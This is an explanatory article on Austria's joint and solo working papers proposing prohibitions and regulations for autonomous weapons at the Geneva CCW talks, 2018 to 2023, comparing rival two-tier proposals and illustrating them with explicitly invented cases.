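# Austria's joint working papers on prohibitions and regulations for autonomous weapons at the Geneva weapons talks

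## The Geneva weapons talks and the idea of two tiers, to early 2021

Since 2014 states have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful weapons, to discuss weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Austria is one of the states that want binding international rules for these weapons. Between 2021 and 2024 it submitted several papers that proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Austria wrote the 2021 contributions with six other states, the August 2022 paper with 22 others, and the 2023 and 2024 papers alone. The talks led up to a Review Conference of the treaty's parties in November 2026.

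### What an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The CCW's term adds "lethal". The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2021), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of armed conflict, described how these weapons work in a position and background paper. Sensors collect information from the surroundings, software compares it with a "target profile" (technical indicators that stand in for a type of target), and a match triggers the strike. The user does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

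The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an anti-tank artillery system that one delegation presented to the Geneva talks as a working example. The crew picks only the area to fire into. The warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 metres across. If the sensors detect a target, the warhead goes off; if they find none, it destroys itself. Nobody can recall the munitions after release. By 2018 the system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

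International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes several duties on the people who plan and launch such an attack. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check the target and limit the harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

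Autonomy complicates all of these in the same way, because the user makes the judgement at launch and the weapon strikes later. The artillery crew judges an area without knowing which vehicle the sensors will find. Over a small patch of open ground, that may be good enough. If a weapon searches a town for hours, a bus may match a target profile meant for military carriers, or the enemy may have stopped using a civilian vehicle that was a lawful target at launch. According to the ICRC, this risk rises with longer duration, a wider area, more strikes and more crowded surroundings.

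Russia and the United States have argued that autonomy could improve compliance through greater precision, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review of the 2019 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The ICRC replies that the fair comparison is between people who choose the specific target and people who do not, and that whatever the first group finds difficult will be harder for the second. This reply works well against the claim that an autonomous drone is better than a remote-controlled one. It is weaker against the anti-tank system, which its presenter compared with a conventional explosive warhead that has a larger footprint, because an artillery crew firing ordinary shells into an area often does not choose individual vehicles either.

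### The convention and its rule of consensus

States adopted the CCW in 1980 and it entered into force in 1983. It is a framework treaty, in which the convention holds the general provisions and separate protocols each deal with one kind of weapon. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a January 2021 policy brief from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, Rosert counted 125 parties to the convention but only 95 to its protocol on mines. By 2026 the convention had 128 parties.

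Autonomous weapons came onto its agenda in 2013, when the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group is open to every party, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part.

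The group's mandate sets its task and the number of days it meets. The parties agree on this short text at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, which is held roughly every five years. The first mandate was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the parties kept it broad on purpose because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was. It covered only discussion, so the group would need a different mandate to negotiate a treaty.

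All of these decisions are made by consensus, which in the CCW means that a text passes only if no party objects. The parties wrote this rule into the GGE's mandate. For the conferences of the parties, its basis is less direct. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers decisions to Article 8 of the convention, under which states adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention itself, which was without a vote. Rosert points out that the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The practice continued, and in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) of the Second Review Conference, the president affirmed that "no decisions have been taken by vote". UN lawyers had advised in 1995 that the parties were free to choose another procedure, and Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority.

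One state can therefore block a treaty, and it can also reduce the time the group has to meet. At the 2018 annual meeting, the parties gave the group seven days for 2019 instead of ten, at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI. A year later, almost all states wanted 30 days over 2020 and 2021. Russia alone insisted on 20, citing the convention's poor finances, and the parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021.

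There are two ways around an objector, and neither is easy. The first is to use Article 8, which lets a majority of parties have a negotiating conference convened. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, puts the threshold at 65. But Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, pointed out that the same article requires protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention, and by custom this lets a single party block the result. The second way is to negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions did to conclude their treaties in 1997 and 2008. They got stronger rules, but some of the states that opposed them were absent from the negotiations. Rosert argues for reforming the CCW instead because, in her view, opponents who keep hearing the arguments in the same room gradually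 adjust their positions.

One or more states submit a working paper, the secretariat numbers it, and the group lists it in an annex to its report. In 2018 the group "noted with appreciation" the papers it had received and took no further formal action on them. A working paper records its sponsors' position but binds nobody, including the sponsors. It offers wording that a chair can use in a summary or draft, and shows publicly which states support that wording. The wording can enter the agreed part of a report only if no delegation blocks it.

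### Austria's opening position

Austria wanted a treaty from early on. During the April 2018 session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti to its list of states calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The list then had 26 states. At the same session, Austria and others proposed that the parties agree on a negotiating mandate that November.

In August Austria, Brazil and Chile put this in writing in a paper that asked the parties to set up a group to "negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" of lethal autonomous weapons. The critical functions are selecting a target and using force against it. Meaningful human control is how well a user must understand a weapon, and how much power over it the user must keep, for its effects to count as a human decision. The UN report of the session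 lists the paper as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14, while the online archive of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, files it under CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7.

That wording sets a goal for the negotiation but doesn't specify which weapons to prohibit or how to limit the others. Some ideas for the content did exist, however. The chair's summary of the 2018 session mentions a comprehensive ban, a positive duty to keep human control, and "prohibitions and restrictions of the type already seen within the CCW framework". The last of these is an early form of the two-tier idea.

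The proposal had plenty of support but no chance of adoption, because the talks worked by consensus. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, a dispatch for the disarmament monitors Reaching Critical Will, wrote that the vast majority of countries wanted to negotiate, and that the United States and Russia had said they would reject such a mandate. Stop Killer Robots also reported a majority. Both were campaigning for a treaty, and their claims cannot be checked against the official report, which refers only to "some delegations" and "other delegations". Germany had offered a milder mandate, to explore and agree options for an "Outcome Document", but that did not pass either. The session ended after one in the morning on 1 September with a recommendation to continue the talks as before.

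The group agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018, then dropped the qualifier and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed the list that November. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states must review new weapons for legality. Under the eleventh, human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with the law. None of the principles prohibits anything, and the group affirmed them all "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". This fell short of what Austria wanted. It had argued in 2019 that national legal reviews might not be enough, since each state conducts them at its own discretion, and that ethics as well as law should determine the human role. At American insistence, the group also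 removed "human control", the phrase at the centre of the 2018 proposal, as a stand-alone term from its 2019 report, which Brazil and Costa Rica, among others, criticised.

For 2020 and 2021, the parties widened the group's mandate slightly to include the "development", and not just the clarification, of a "normative and operational framework". That phrase could cover anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. The 2020 round closed in April 2021 without an agreed report. The chair's own summary again listed the options, including a binding instrument with prohibitions, regulations, positive obligations or some combination of these.

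### The Red Cross position of May 2021

The ICRC had been urging limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but had not said whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it recommended making them law, with two prohibitions and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's proposal would first prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If users cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit its effects as IHL requires, or explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person. The ICRC was mainly concerned about machine learning, because it can make a weapon's workings opaque and can alter its targeting during use. Existing law forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, so this prohibition would largely specify which autonomous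 weapons that rule covers.

The second prohibition goes further, covering systems designed or used to apply force against people. The legal argument for it is that whether a person is a lawful target depends on conduct and intent, which can change in a moment, and that a target profile cannot include all the ways people surrender or are wounded. The ethical argument is that a machine process should not determine who lives and who dies. The ICRC took the ban on anti-personnel mines as its precedent and noted that, mines aside, it knew of no autonomous weapon then in use against people. States could therefore accept the prohibition in 2021 without giving up much, at least if they had no plans to build such a weapon.

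All remaining systems would be lawful within limits:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as radars or warships;
- on the duration, geographical area and scale of use;
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on human supervision, so that an operator can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC based these limits on what armed forces already did, but the limits would still restrict some weapons. The anti-tank system, for example, attacks a military object within a small area, but an operator who cannot recall it cannot intervene in time.

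Diplomats call this structure a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons and the second regulates all others. Bruun (2024) notes in the SIPRI study *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the approach is common in arms control and that three of the CCW's five protocols already mix prohibitions with restrictions. States have also used the term for other divisions. In one version, the first tier bans "fully" autonomous weapons and the second limits "partially" autonomous ones. In another, the first tier governs development and the second governs use.

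The ICRC's version gave states that wanted a treaty the content the 2018 proposal had lacked. It also avoided the dispute over where full autonomy begins, because it based its limits on a weapon's predictability, its target and how people use it. A government that relied on air defences against incoming missiles could support it without giving them up. The ICRC is also respected by lawyers and armed forces, though it attends CCW meetings only as an observer and takes no part in decisions. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that "many states are likely to take their cues from the ICRC". If they did, he expected the argument to move on to what the terms meant, starting with what makes an autonomous weapon "unpredictable". The ICRC had left that open too, and offered to work out with states exactly what the prohibitions would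 cover.

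## The joint papers of 2021 and 2022

### The seven-state contributions of 2021

Austria already had regular partners by the time the ICRC published its position. In 2020 it had made a joint submission with Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand, according to *Areas of Alignment* (2021) by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. All but Belgium and Germany kept working together in 2021. Belgium's ambassador, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, was now chairing the GGE, and Germany was drafting proposals with France.

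The seven submitted one text between April and June 2021 and another for the September session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Both were written contributions rather than formal working papers, and neither has a number in UNODA's list for 2021.

In the 2021 paper, the seven states proposed recommendations for the GGE to send to the Review Conference that December. Bruun (2022), in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of the 2021 talks, cites the paper for the positions that complying with IHL requires value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines, and that a responsible human chain of command must stay in charge. Proportionality is the clearest case of such a judgement, because civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit. France,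 Japan, Russia and the United States answered the first position by arguing that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could even improve compliance.

The September text was about ethics. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's IHRC, quotes its main passages. The seven wanted states to ask whether they should use a weapon, as well as whether they lawfully could. They wrote that losing meaningful human control would undermine both IHL and human rights law and violate human dignity. They concluded that states needed limits on autonomy and "positive and negative obligations". A negative obligation is a prohibition, and a positive one is a duty to do something, such as keeping an operator informed, so the phrase outlines the two tiers.

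Members of the group made more specific proposals individually. Brazil, Chile and Mexico called for bans on autonomous weapons that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, leave nobody responsible, or are too complex for a person to understand. Austria asked in September for "clear legally binding rules" on what was unacceptable and what states would accept within agreed limits. A separate group of ten states, most of them Latin American, also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC did. Stop Killer Robots' *CSKR Statement to the informal discussions* (2021) welcomed "a clear movement" in states' submissions towards combining prohibitions with positive obligations.

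### The failed session of December 2021

The GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Pecsteen's draft at first used a French–German version of the two tiers, which separated "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. Several delegations doubted that rules could be based on levels of autonomy. Bruun found that by the autumn, agreement seemed to be forming that rules should depend on how people use a weapon, and that states should prohibit any autonomous weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

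For the final session, from 2 to 8 December, the chair proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration recording the progress so far and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration went too far and wanted to keep to language states had already agreed, such as the eleven guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico objected that a declaration repeating the principles would ignore everything the group had done since 2019. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Most delegations wanted the term "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it. Russia rejected the chair's whole plan and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

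The group agreed on a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had reached no consensus. Pecsteen issued the rest as a chair's summary on his own responsibility. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter on the following year, Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a few others, particularly India and Cuba. But the United States had also objected to important parts of the plan, so Russia's consent alone would not have produced the declaration Austria wanted.

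Informal talks saved the GGE's mandate. The Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking the existing protocols into account as examples. It allotted ten days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. On 17 December Switzerland (2021) spoke for sixteen states, including all seven states that wrote the joint contributions. It told the conference that the way the GGE's work ended the week before had "disappointed us deeply". It also asked states to use the veto responsibly and seldom.

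### The paper of 23 states

The 2022 talks began on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to postpone the meeting, partly because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegations spent two of the five days arguing over whether and how to proceed. The new chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, then made the meeting informal, which freed it from the usual rules of procedure and let delegations discuss one another's written proposals. The group met formally again from 25 to 29 July.

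Among the ten working papers of that year is CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.4, dated 8 August, shortly after the July session. Its submitters, Argentina and 22 other states (2022), were:

- from Europe: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta and Switzerland;
- from Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay;
- from Africa, Asia and the Pacific: Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and the State of Palestine.

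Most of the states that submitted the paper came from two existing groups. Six had written the 2021 contributions, and another 12 came from the group of ten, which had grown to 13 by the end of 2021. The others were Belgium, Liechtenstein, Malta, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Brazil was the only one of the 2021 seven that did not join, most likely because its ambassador was chairing the talks. Belgium had also been absent from the joint texts in the year it held the chair, and it rejoined in 2022.

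The 23 framed their paper as a list of things the GGE should do, with the main proposals in three paragraphs. In paragraph 10 they ask the group to recognise that autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with IHL "are de facto already prohibited", and that states must not develop, deploy or use them. They add that a weapon selecting and engaging targets without any human control would be unlawful and ethically questionable, "particularly with regard to human dignity". Switzerland had used almost the same sentence in a speech in October 2021. This addition is more contentious than the rest of paragraph 10 because it presents human control as an existing legal requirement, which several military powers had disputed the year before.

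Under paragraph 11, the first tier, states would commit to work together to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements", in a way that "addresses ethical imperatives". The first part of this commitment resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on weapons that target people, is missing, though the reference to ethics could cover it. The 23 probably could not agree on it. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines had supported limits of this kind in 2021, while Switzerland had questioned whether they were legally feasible.

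Paragraph 12 is the second tier. For all other autonomous weapons, states would agree on limits and other regulations, with these examples:

- limits on the type of target;
- limits on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates;
- human control sufficient to oversee the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it;
- clear procedures to keep operators informed and able to control the weapon.

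Most of this also follows the ICRC. The 23 left out its suggestion to confine some weapons to places without civilians, and added the point about procedures. They set no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. The paragraph lists subjects for negotiators, but nobody could apply it as a rule yet.

The paper does not use the words "legally binding". Boulanin counts it among the proposals that expressly call for a binding instrument, but it contains no such call. The 23 come closest in paragraph 14, where they describe voluntary measures as useful but "not a replacement for" international rules. Most of the submitters did want a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists a separate call for a legally binding instrument by twelve states, all of which also submitted WP.4. Two more submitters, Chile and Mexico, set out the possible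 content of a treaty in *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). Switzerland, however, had not supported a binding instrument in 2021. Leaving the legal form open probably made the wider group possible, but it also meant that a state could endorse every paragraph without committing itself to a treaty.

The 23 states put some pressure on the CCW by expressing "deep disappointment" at the failure of 2021 and writing that the forum needed a substantive outcome to remain a viable place for the issue. They also considered national legal reviews of new weapons useful but insufficient, as Austria had argued in 2019.

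### A second two-tier paper

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted their own two-tier proposal, WP.7, dated 9 August 2022. None of them had signed WP.4. The GGE's report also lists Italy as a submitter, but the paper itself does not. WP.4 and WP.7 start from the same premise but define the tiers differently.

| Point | Argentina and 22 other states (WP.4) | Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (WP.7) |
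|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL are already prohibited in effect | The same, with reference to international law as a whole |
| Weapons covered | "Autonomous weapon systems" | "Lethal" systems only |
| First tier | Weapons not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements | "Fully autonomous" weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command |
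| Limits on use | Type of target, duration, area and scale | Type of target, area and time, varying with the situation |
| Intervention | Timely intervention and deactivation | Ability to deactivate if necessary, "unless technically not feasible" |
| Testing and accountability | National weapon reviews; humans remain accountable | Legal reviews, testing, certification, training, investigation and prosecution |
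| Ethics | Human dignity; the prohibition must address ethical imperatives | "Relevant ethical perspectives" guide the work |
| Forum | The CCW must produce results to remain viable | The CCW "remains the appropriate forum" |

The ban in WP.7 is very narrow. Suppose an officer sends a drone over a city for six hours to look for military vehicles, using recognition software whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. The drone is not "completely outside" human control, because an officer launched it on a defined mission, and it is not outside a chain of command. WP.7's first tier would therefore not ban it, whereas WP.4 could prohibit it for its unpredictability alone. It is hard to think of a weapon that an army would want and WP.7 would ban, since commanders have military reasons to keep their weapons under command.

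WP.7's second tier closes much of this gap. It would let states develop or use a weapon with autonomous features only if commanders understand it well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. The officer's drone would also fail that test. WP.7 is more exact than WP.4 here because it assigns duties at each stage: developers test and certify the system, commanders set limits on the mission, and a human approves any substantial change to it. The seven sponsors also proposed after-action reviews and ways to report violations, which WP.4 does not mention.

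The clearest practical difference between WP.4 and WP.7 concerns weapons that nobody can stop after firing, such as the anti-tank munitions discussed at the 2018 session. A rule built strictly on WP.4's third example would exclude these munitions. WP.7's exception for cases where deactivation is "technically not feasible" would allow them if they met the other conditions. This exception makes sense for a munition that searches a small area for a short time, but as drafted it is not limited to such munitions, and a manufacturer could make a weapon qualify by designing it without a communication link.

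WP.7 does not explicitly call for a treaty either, and a political declaration could have contained everything it proposed. Its sponsors wanted the parties to "commit" to both tiers and carry out that commitment through further work at national level. They also balanced humanitarian concerns against access to technology with both civilian and military uses.

### The case that existing law suffices

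Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a milder set of *Principles and Good Practices* (WP.2). Boulanin groups it with a British paper and a Russian one, all three based on the view that IHL is sufficient and that states need only voluntary measures to help them comply. The American delegation did not reject the two-tier idea, and acknowledged that it and the principles were not necessarily mutually exclusive. But it called a decision on a binding instrument premature, arguing that "form should follow function" and that states should first agree on which limits they need.

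India, Russia and the United States had all argued in 2021 that existing humanitarian law was enough. This premise leads to the main objection to both two-tier papers: if the law already forbids every weapon that cannot comply with it, a new ban on such weapons adds nothing. WP.4 is especially open to this objection because its paragraph 10 concedes that the law already forbids these weapons.

States agree on the principle but disagree about which weapons it covers. In 2021 Austria and Brazil held that lawful attacks depend on human judgements that nobody can delegate, while Russia and the United States thought delegation might be lawful and even beneficial. Two governments with these views could apply the same rule in good faith to the same weapon, and one would ban it and the other would field it, an outcome the ICRC warned of. A specific rule settles what "cannot obey" means before a government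 has paid for the weapon and has reason to defend it.

The CCW has a precedent for this in its 1995 protocol, which banned blinding lasers although states still disagreed over whether anyone could use them lawfully. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also cite cluster munitions. Some governments called the general law adequate for those too, but others wrote a separate treaty, which had 110 parties by 2021. The two organisations say it influenced even the United States, which did not join and had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the treaty's adoption.

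These precedents support specific rules in general better than they support paragraph 11 of WP.4. The laser protocol identifies a weapon by its purpose, which is to blind people. Paragraph 11 identifies one by whether it is predictable enough "to meet legal requirements", which depends on the very law whose meaning is in dispute. The objection therefore largely holds against paragraph 11 until states agree on how much predictability is enough and how to test for it. It is weaker against paragraph 12, because existing law does not cap how long a weapon may search for targets. Such a cap would bind even a commander who sincerely believed that a longer search was lawful.

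A time limit fixed in advance could rule out a long patrol over empty sea that endangers no civilian, and opponents of regulation warned in 2021 that early rules could mean losing humanitarian as well as military benefits. WP.7 addresses this by letting the limits vary with the situation. That makes these problems less likely, but it returns much of the decision to the state using the weapon.

Portugal had proposed a non-binding compendium of existing law as a compromise in 2021. Australia, India, Russia and the United States took up the idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction". A compendium could help governments that do not know the rules, but it could not settle disputes between governments that interpret them differently.

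### What the 2022 report kept

Damico's first draft of the GGE's report included possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, and language on what IHL requires of the people involved. Many delegations welcomed the effort. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most of the draft and spent much of their speaking time on procedure. The group had removed most of this language by the time it adopted the report on 29 July.

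In its final text, the Group of Governmental Experts (2022) listed the options that delegations had discussed. One option, which "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", is the two-tier approach. Others were a binding instrument, a non-binding one, clarification of existing duties, and "the option that no further legal measures are needed". The group expressed no preference among them. It did not keep WP.4's prohibition of unpredictable weapons or its limits on targets, duration and area. It recalled that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited, that states bear responsibility for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

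The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals the following year. Boulanin nevertheless found that positions had moved closer and that most states accepted two tiers as one possible way forward, but that a handful of opponents had kept this out of the report. Chile and Mexico concluded that an effective ban would have to come from another forum, while France, India and the United States still preferred the CCW. Austria kept both options open. In October it read out the 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) at the UN General Assembly, and it continued to submit papers in Geneva.

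## Austria's own papers of 2023 and 2024 and the rival drafts

After writing with partners in 2021 and 2022, Austria submitted its next two papers alone. UNODA lists Austria as the only submitter of the first, CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.1/Rev.1, which is dated 3 March 2023, three days before the GGE's first session of that year. Austria continued to work with its partners, and in May it held a side event on unpredictable weapons with Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland.

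Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) is little more than a page long. It is firmer on legal form than the joint paper of 23 states, which had left open whether new rules should be legally binding. Austria wrote that "further international legal regulation is necessary", but did not say whether this should be a CCW protocol or a separate treaty.

### Three conditions

Austria places its duties on the people who authorise the use of an autonomous weapon, in practice mostly commanders:

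1. They must have an "adequate functional understanding" of the system. They need to know what will make it apply force, including by mistake, and they must be able to trace the outcome back to human agency.
2. They must assess the context, meaning what could trigger an attack in that environment over that period.
3. They must limit the duration, the area and the number of engagements as far as they need to in order to judge the likely outcome. They must also be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate the system if it would otherwise go on working outside the context they assessed.

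The word "functional" in the first condition presumably means that an officer must know what triggers the weapon but need not read the software's code. With machine learning, even the trigger is hard to know, because developers may know how often an image-recognition system made mistakes in tests without knowing which features of an image it responds to. Austria does not say whether knowing the error rate would count as adequate understanding.

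The 23 states had proposed limits on "scale", which Austria turned into a limit on the number of engagements. A gun with 500 rounds can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, unlike a drone with one warhead. The GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), the chair's later draft of a possible instrument, includes the same limit. But Austria left out limits on the type of target, which came first in the 23 states' list. The three conditions would not confine a weapon to radars or warships, for example, even though a commander can hardly foresee an outcome without knowing what the weapon attacks.

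Austria also found a better rule for weapons that nobody can recall, such as the anti-tank munitions discussed in 2018. The 23 states' example would exclude these weapons, while the European paper of 2022 would excuse them. Austria requires the power to stop a weapon only if its continued functioning would take it outside the context the commander judged. A munition that searches a small circle for a few seconds is unlikely to leave that context, but one that loiters for hours could.

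Austria applies the same three conditions in both tiers. The regulation requires commanders to meet all three whenever they use a permitted weapon. Austria would prohibit any weapon whose design makes them impossible to meet. In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, a commentary for the campaign group Article 36, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) described this as defining a prohibition through a set of positive obligations. Negotiators would not need to define "full" autonomy or list banned weapons. Austria also partly explained the 23 states' phrase "sufficiently predictable" by treating a weapon as predictable enough if its commander can make these three judgements about it.

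This partly answers an objection that SIPRI (2023) recorded from several states, that unpredictability is a poor basis for a ban because it depends on the context. Austria's scheme bans a weapon only if it is too unpredictable to use anywhere. A weapon that is too unpredictable for a town but not for the open sea is unlawful in the town and lawful at sea.

The difficulty is that almost every weapon can comply with IHL somewhere. *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023) reported that in March 2023 Russia wanted to prohibit only weapons that could never comply with IHL. Russia argued that, since highly autonomous weapons were already in service, all such weapons might be usable in some circumstances. Austria's first condition is its best defence against this argument, because a commander who does not know what triggers a weapon will not know it anywhere, including at sea. The wording could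 be tighter, however. Austria would ban systems that "cannot meet all three" conditions. The natural reading is that failing one is enough, but a government defending its weapon could claim that a system is banned only if it fails all three.

Austria asked states to "constantly review and reassess" any change in how a system works, from research through to use, including changes in the datasets behind it, but did not propose to ban machine learning. National legal reviews take place before a state fields a weapon, and software that changes afterwards may no longer behave as it did during the review. Austria's proposal would allow a state to update recognition software between missions and test it again, but would hardly allow updates in mid-flight, because nobody would have time to review the change. Austria also wanted an international framework under which states would regularly review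 how they were carrying out the rules, but it did not say who would conduct the reviews or what would happen to a state that failed.

### The clause on human dignity

The paper's second prohibition covers autonomous weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", regardless of the three conditions. The manner must also offend against humanity or the public conscience. These two standards come from a long-standing safeguard in the law of war that protects civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a weapon. The GGE had affirmed this safeguard in 2019.

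Taken literally, the clause bans only some anti-personnel systems. "In a manner that" normally limits a ban to part of a group, which implies that some ways of targeting people respect their dignity. Austria gives no example of either kind. It might have meant to ban a weapon that selects people by ethnicity and not one that defends a ship against boarders, but the text does not make that distinction.

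On a broader reading, every machine that selects a human target violates dignity, because no person has considered the individual it kills. The clause would then state the reason for a complete ban. The seven-state text of September 2021 only partly supports this reading, because its dignity objection was to losing human control rather than to targeting people. Moyes and Sohrabi wrote only that Austria was "creating space for" a prohibition on anti-personnel systems. The literal reading is stronger, and a state that wanted to keep such weapons would certainly adopt it.

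In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), its statement after the May session, the ICRC repeated its call for a flat ban on targeting people. The State of Palestine proposed a similar ban in a paper that year. An official can apply such a ban by finding out what a weapon is for, but applying Austria's clause requires a moral judgement about the weapon, which the government that owns it will usually make in its own favour.

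Austria had no co-sponsors this time, so it chose this wording itself. It probably wanted a clause acceptable to states that had doubts about a flat ban, such as Switzerland. Oddly, it used firmer language for the vaguer of its two prohibitions, saying that systems that violate dignity "must" be prohibited, while those that fail the three conditions "should" be.

### Three invented cases

The following three cases and their numbers are invented. The first is a drone that homes in on military radars and carries a single warhead. The second is the same drone on a much longer mission, with software that updates itself in flight. The third is a sentry gun that fires on people without a guard's approval. It covers a half-circle with a radius of 300 metres, an area of about 0.14 square kilometres.

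| Austria's test | Anti-radar drone: 10 km² of farmland, 30 minutes | Same drone: a city of 200 km², 12 hours, self-updating recogniser | Sentry gun: fenced strip of 0.14 km², 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Met. It attacks signals that match three stored radar types, and the crew know which civilian radars resemble them | Not met. What triggers a strike in the twelfth hour may differ from what did at launch | Met. It fires at any human-shaped heat source that crosses a line |
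| Context | Met, if staff have checked for civilian radars and for homes near likely targets | Not met. A check at 6 a.m. is no guide to the streets at 6 p.m. | Met, if the fence keeps civilians out |
| Limits and power to stop | Met. One strike at most, and a radio link for recalling the drone | Not met. The operator has a link but cannot tell when the drone's behaviour has changed | Met. Five engagements at most, and a guard can switch it off |
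| Dignity clause | Does not apply, since the target is an object | Does not apply, for the same reason | Depends on the reading |

Multiplying area by time gives a rough idea of how much the commander has to foresee. The first mission comes to 5 square-kilometre-hours and the second to 2,400, or 480 times as much. This difference is why a commander can vouch for the first mission but not the second, though it does not make the second 480 times as dangerous.

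If the crew switch off the updating and return the drone to its limits of 10 square kilometres and 30 minutes, it meets all three conditions again. Austria's text therefore forbids the city mission but leaves the drone itself lawful. If the manufacturer has built the drone so that nobody can switch off the updating, no commander can meet the first condition, and the text bans the drone.

The sentry gun meets the three conditions because it is crude. It shoots at human-shaped heat sources, so a commander who understands it knows that it will shoot a soldier who walks towards it to surrender. Using it where enemies might surrender would break existing law, but the three conditions would not ban the gun itself. The ICRC's rule would ban it, while under Austria's paper only the dignity clause could, and only on its broader reading. If a guard had to approve each shot, the gun would no longer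 be an autonomous weapon and none of these rules would cover it.

### The American-led draft articles

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States followed their 2022 proposal for voluntary principles with a longer text. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) set out seven articles in the style of a treaty. Poland joined the six states in a later revision that year.

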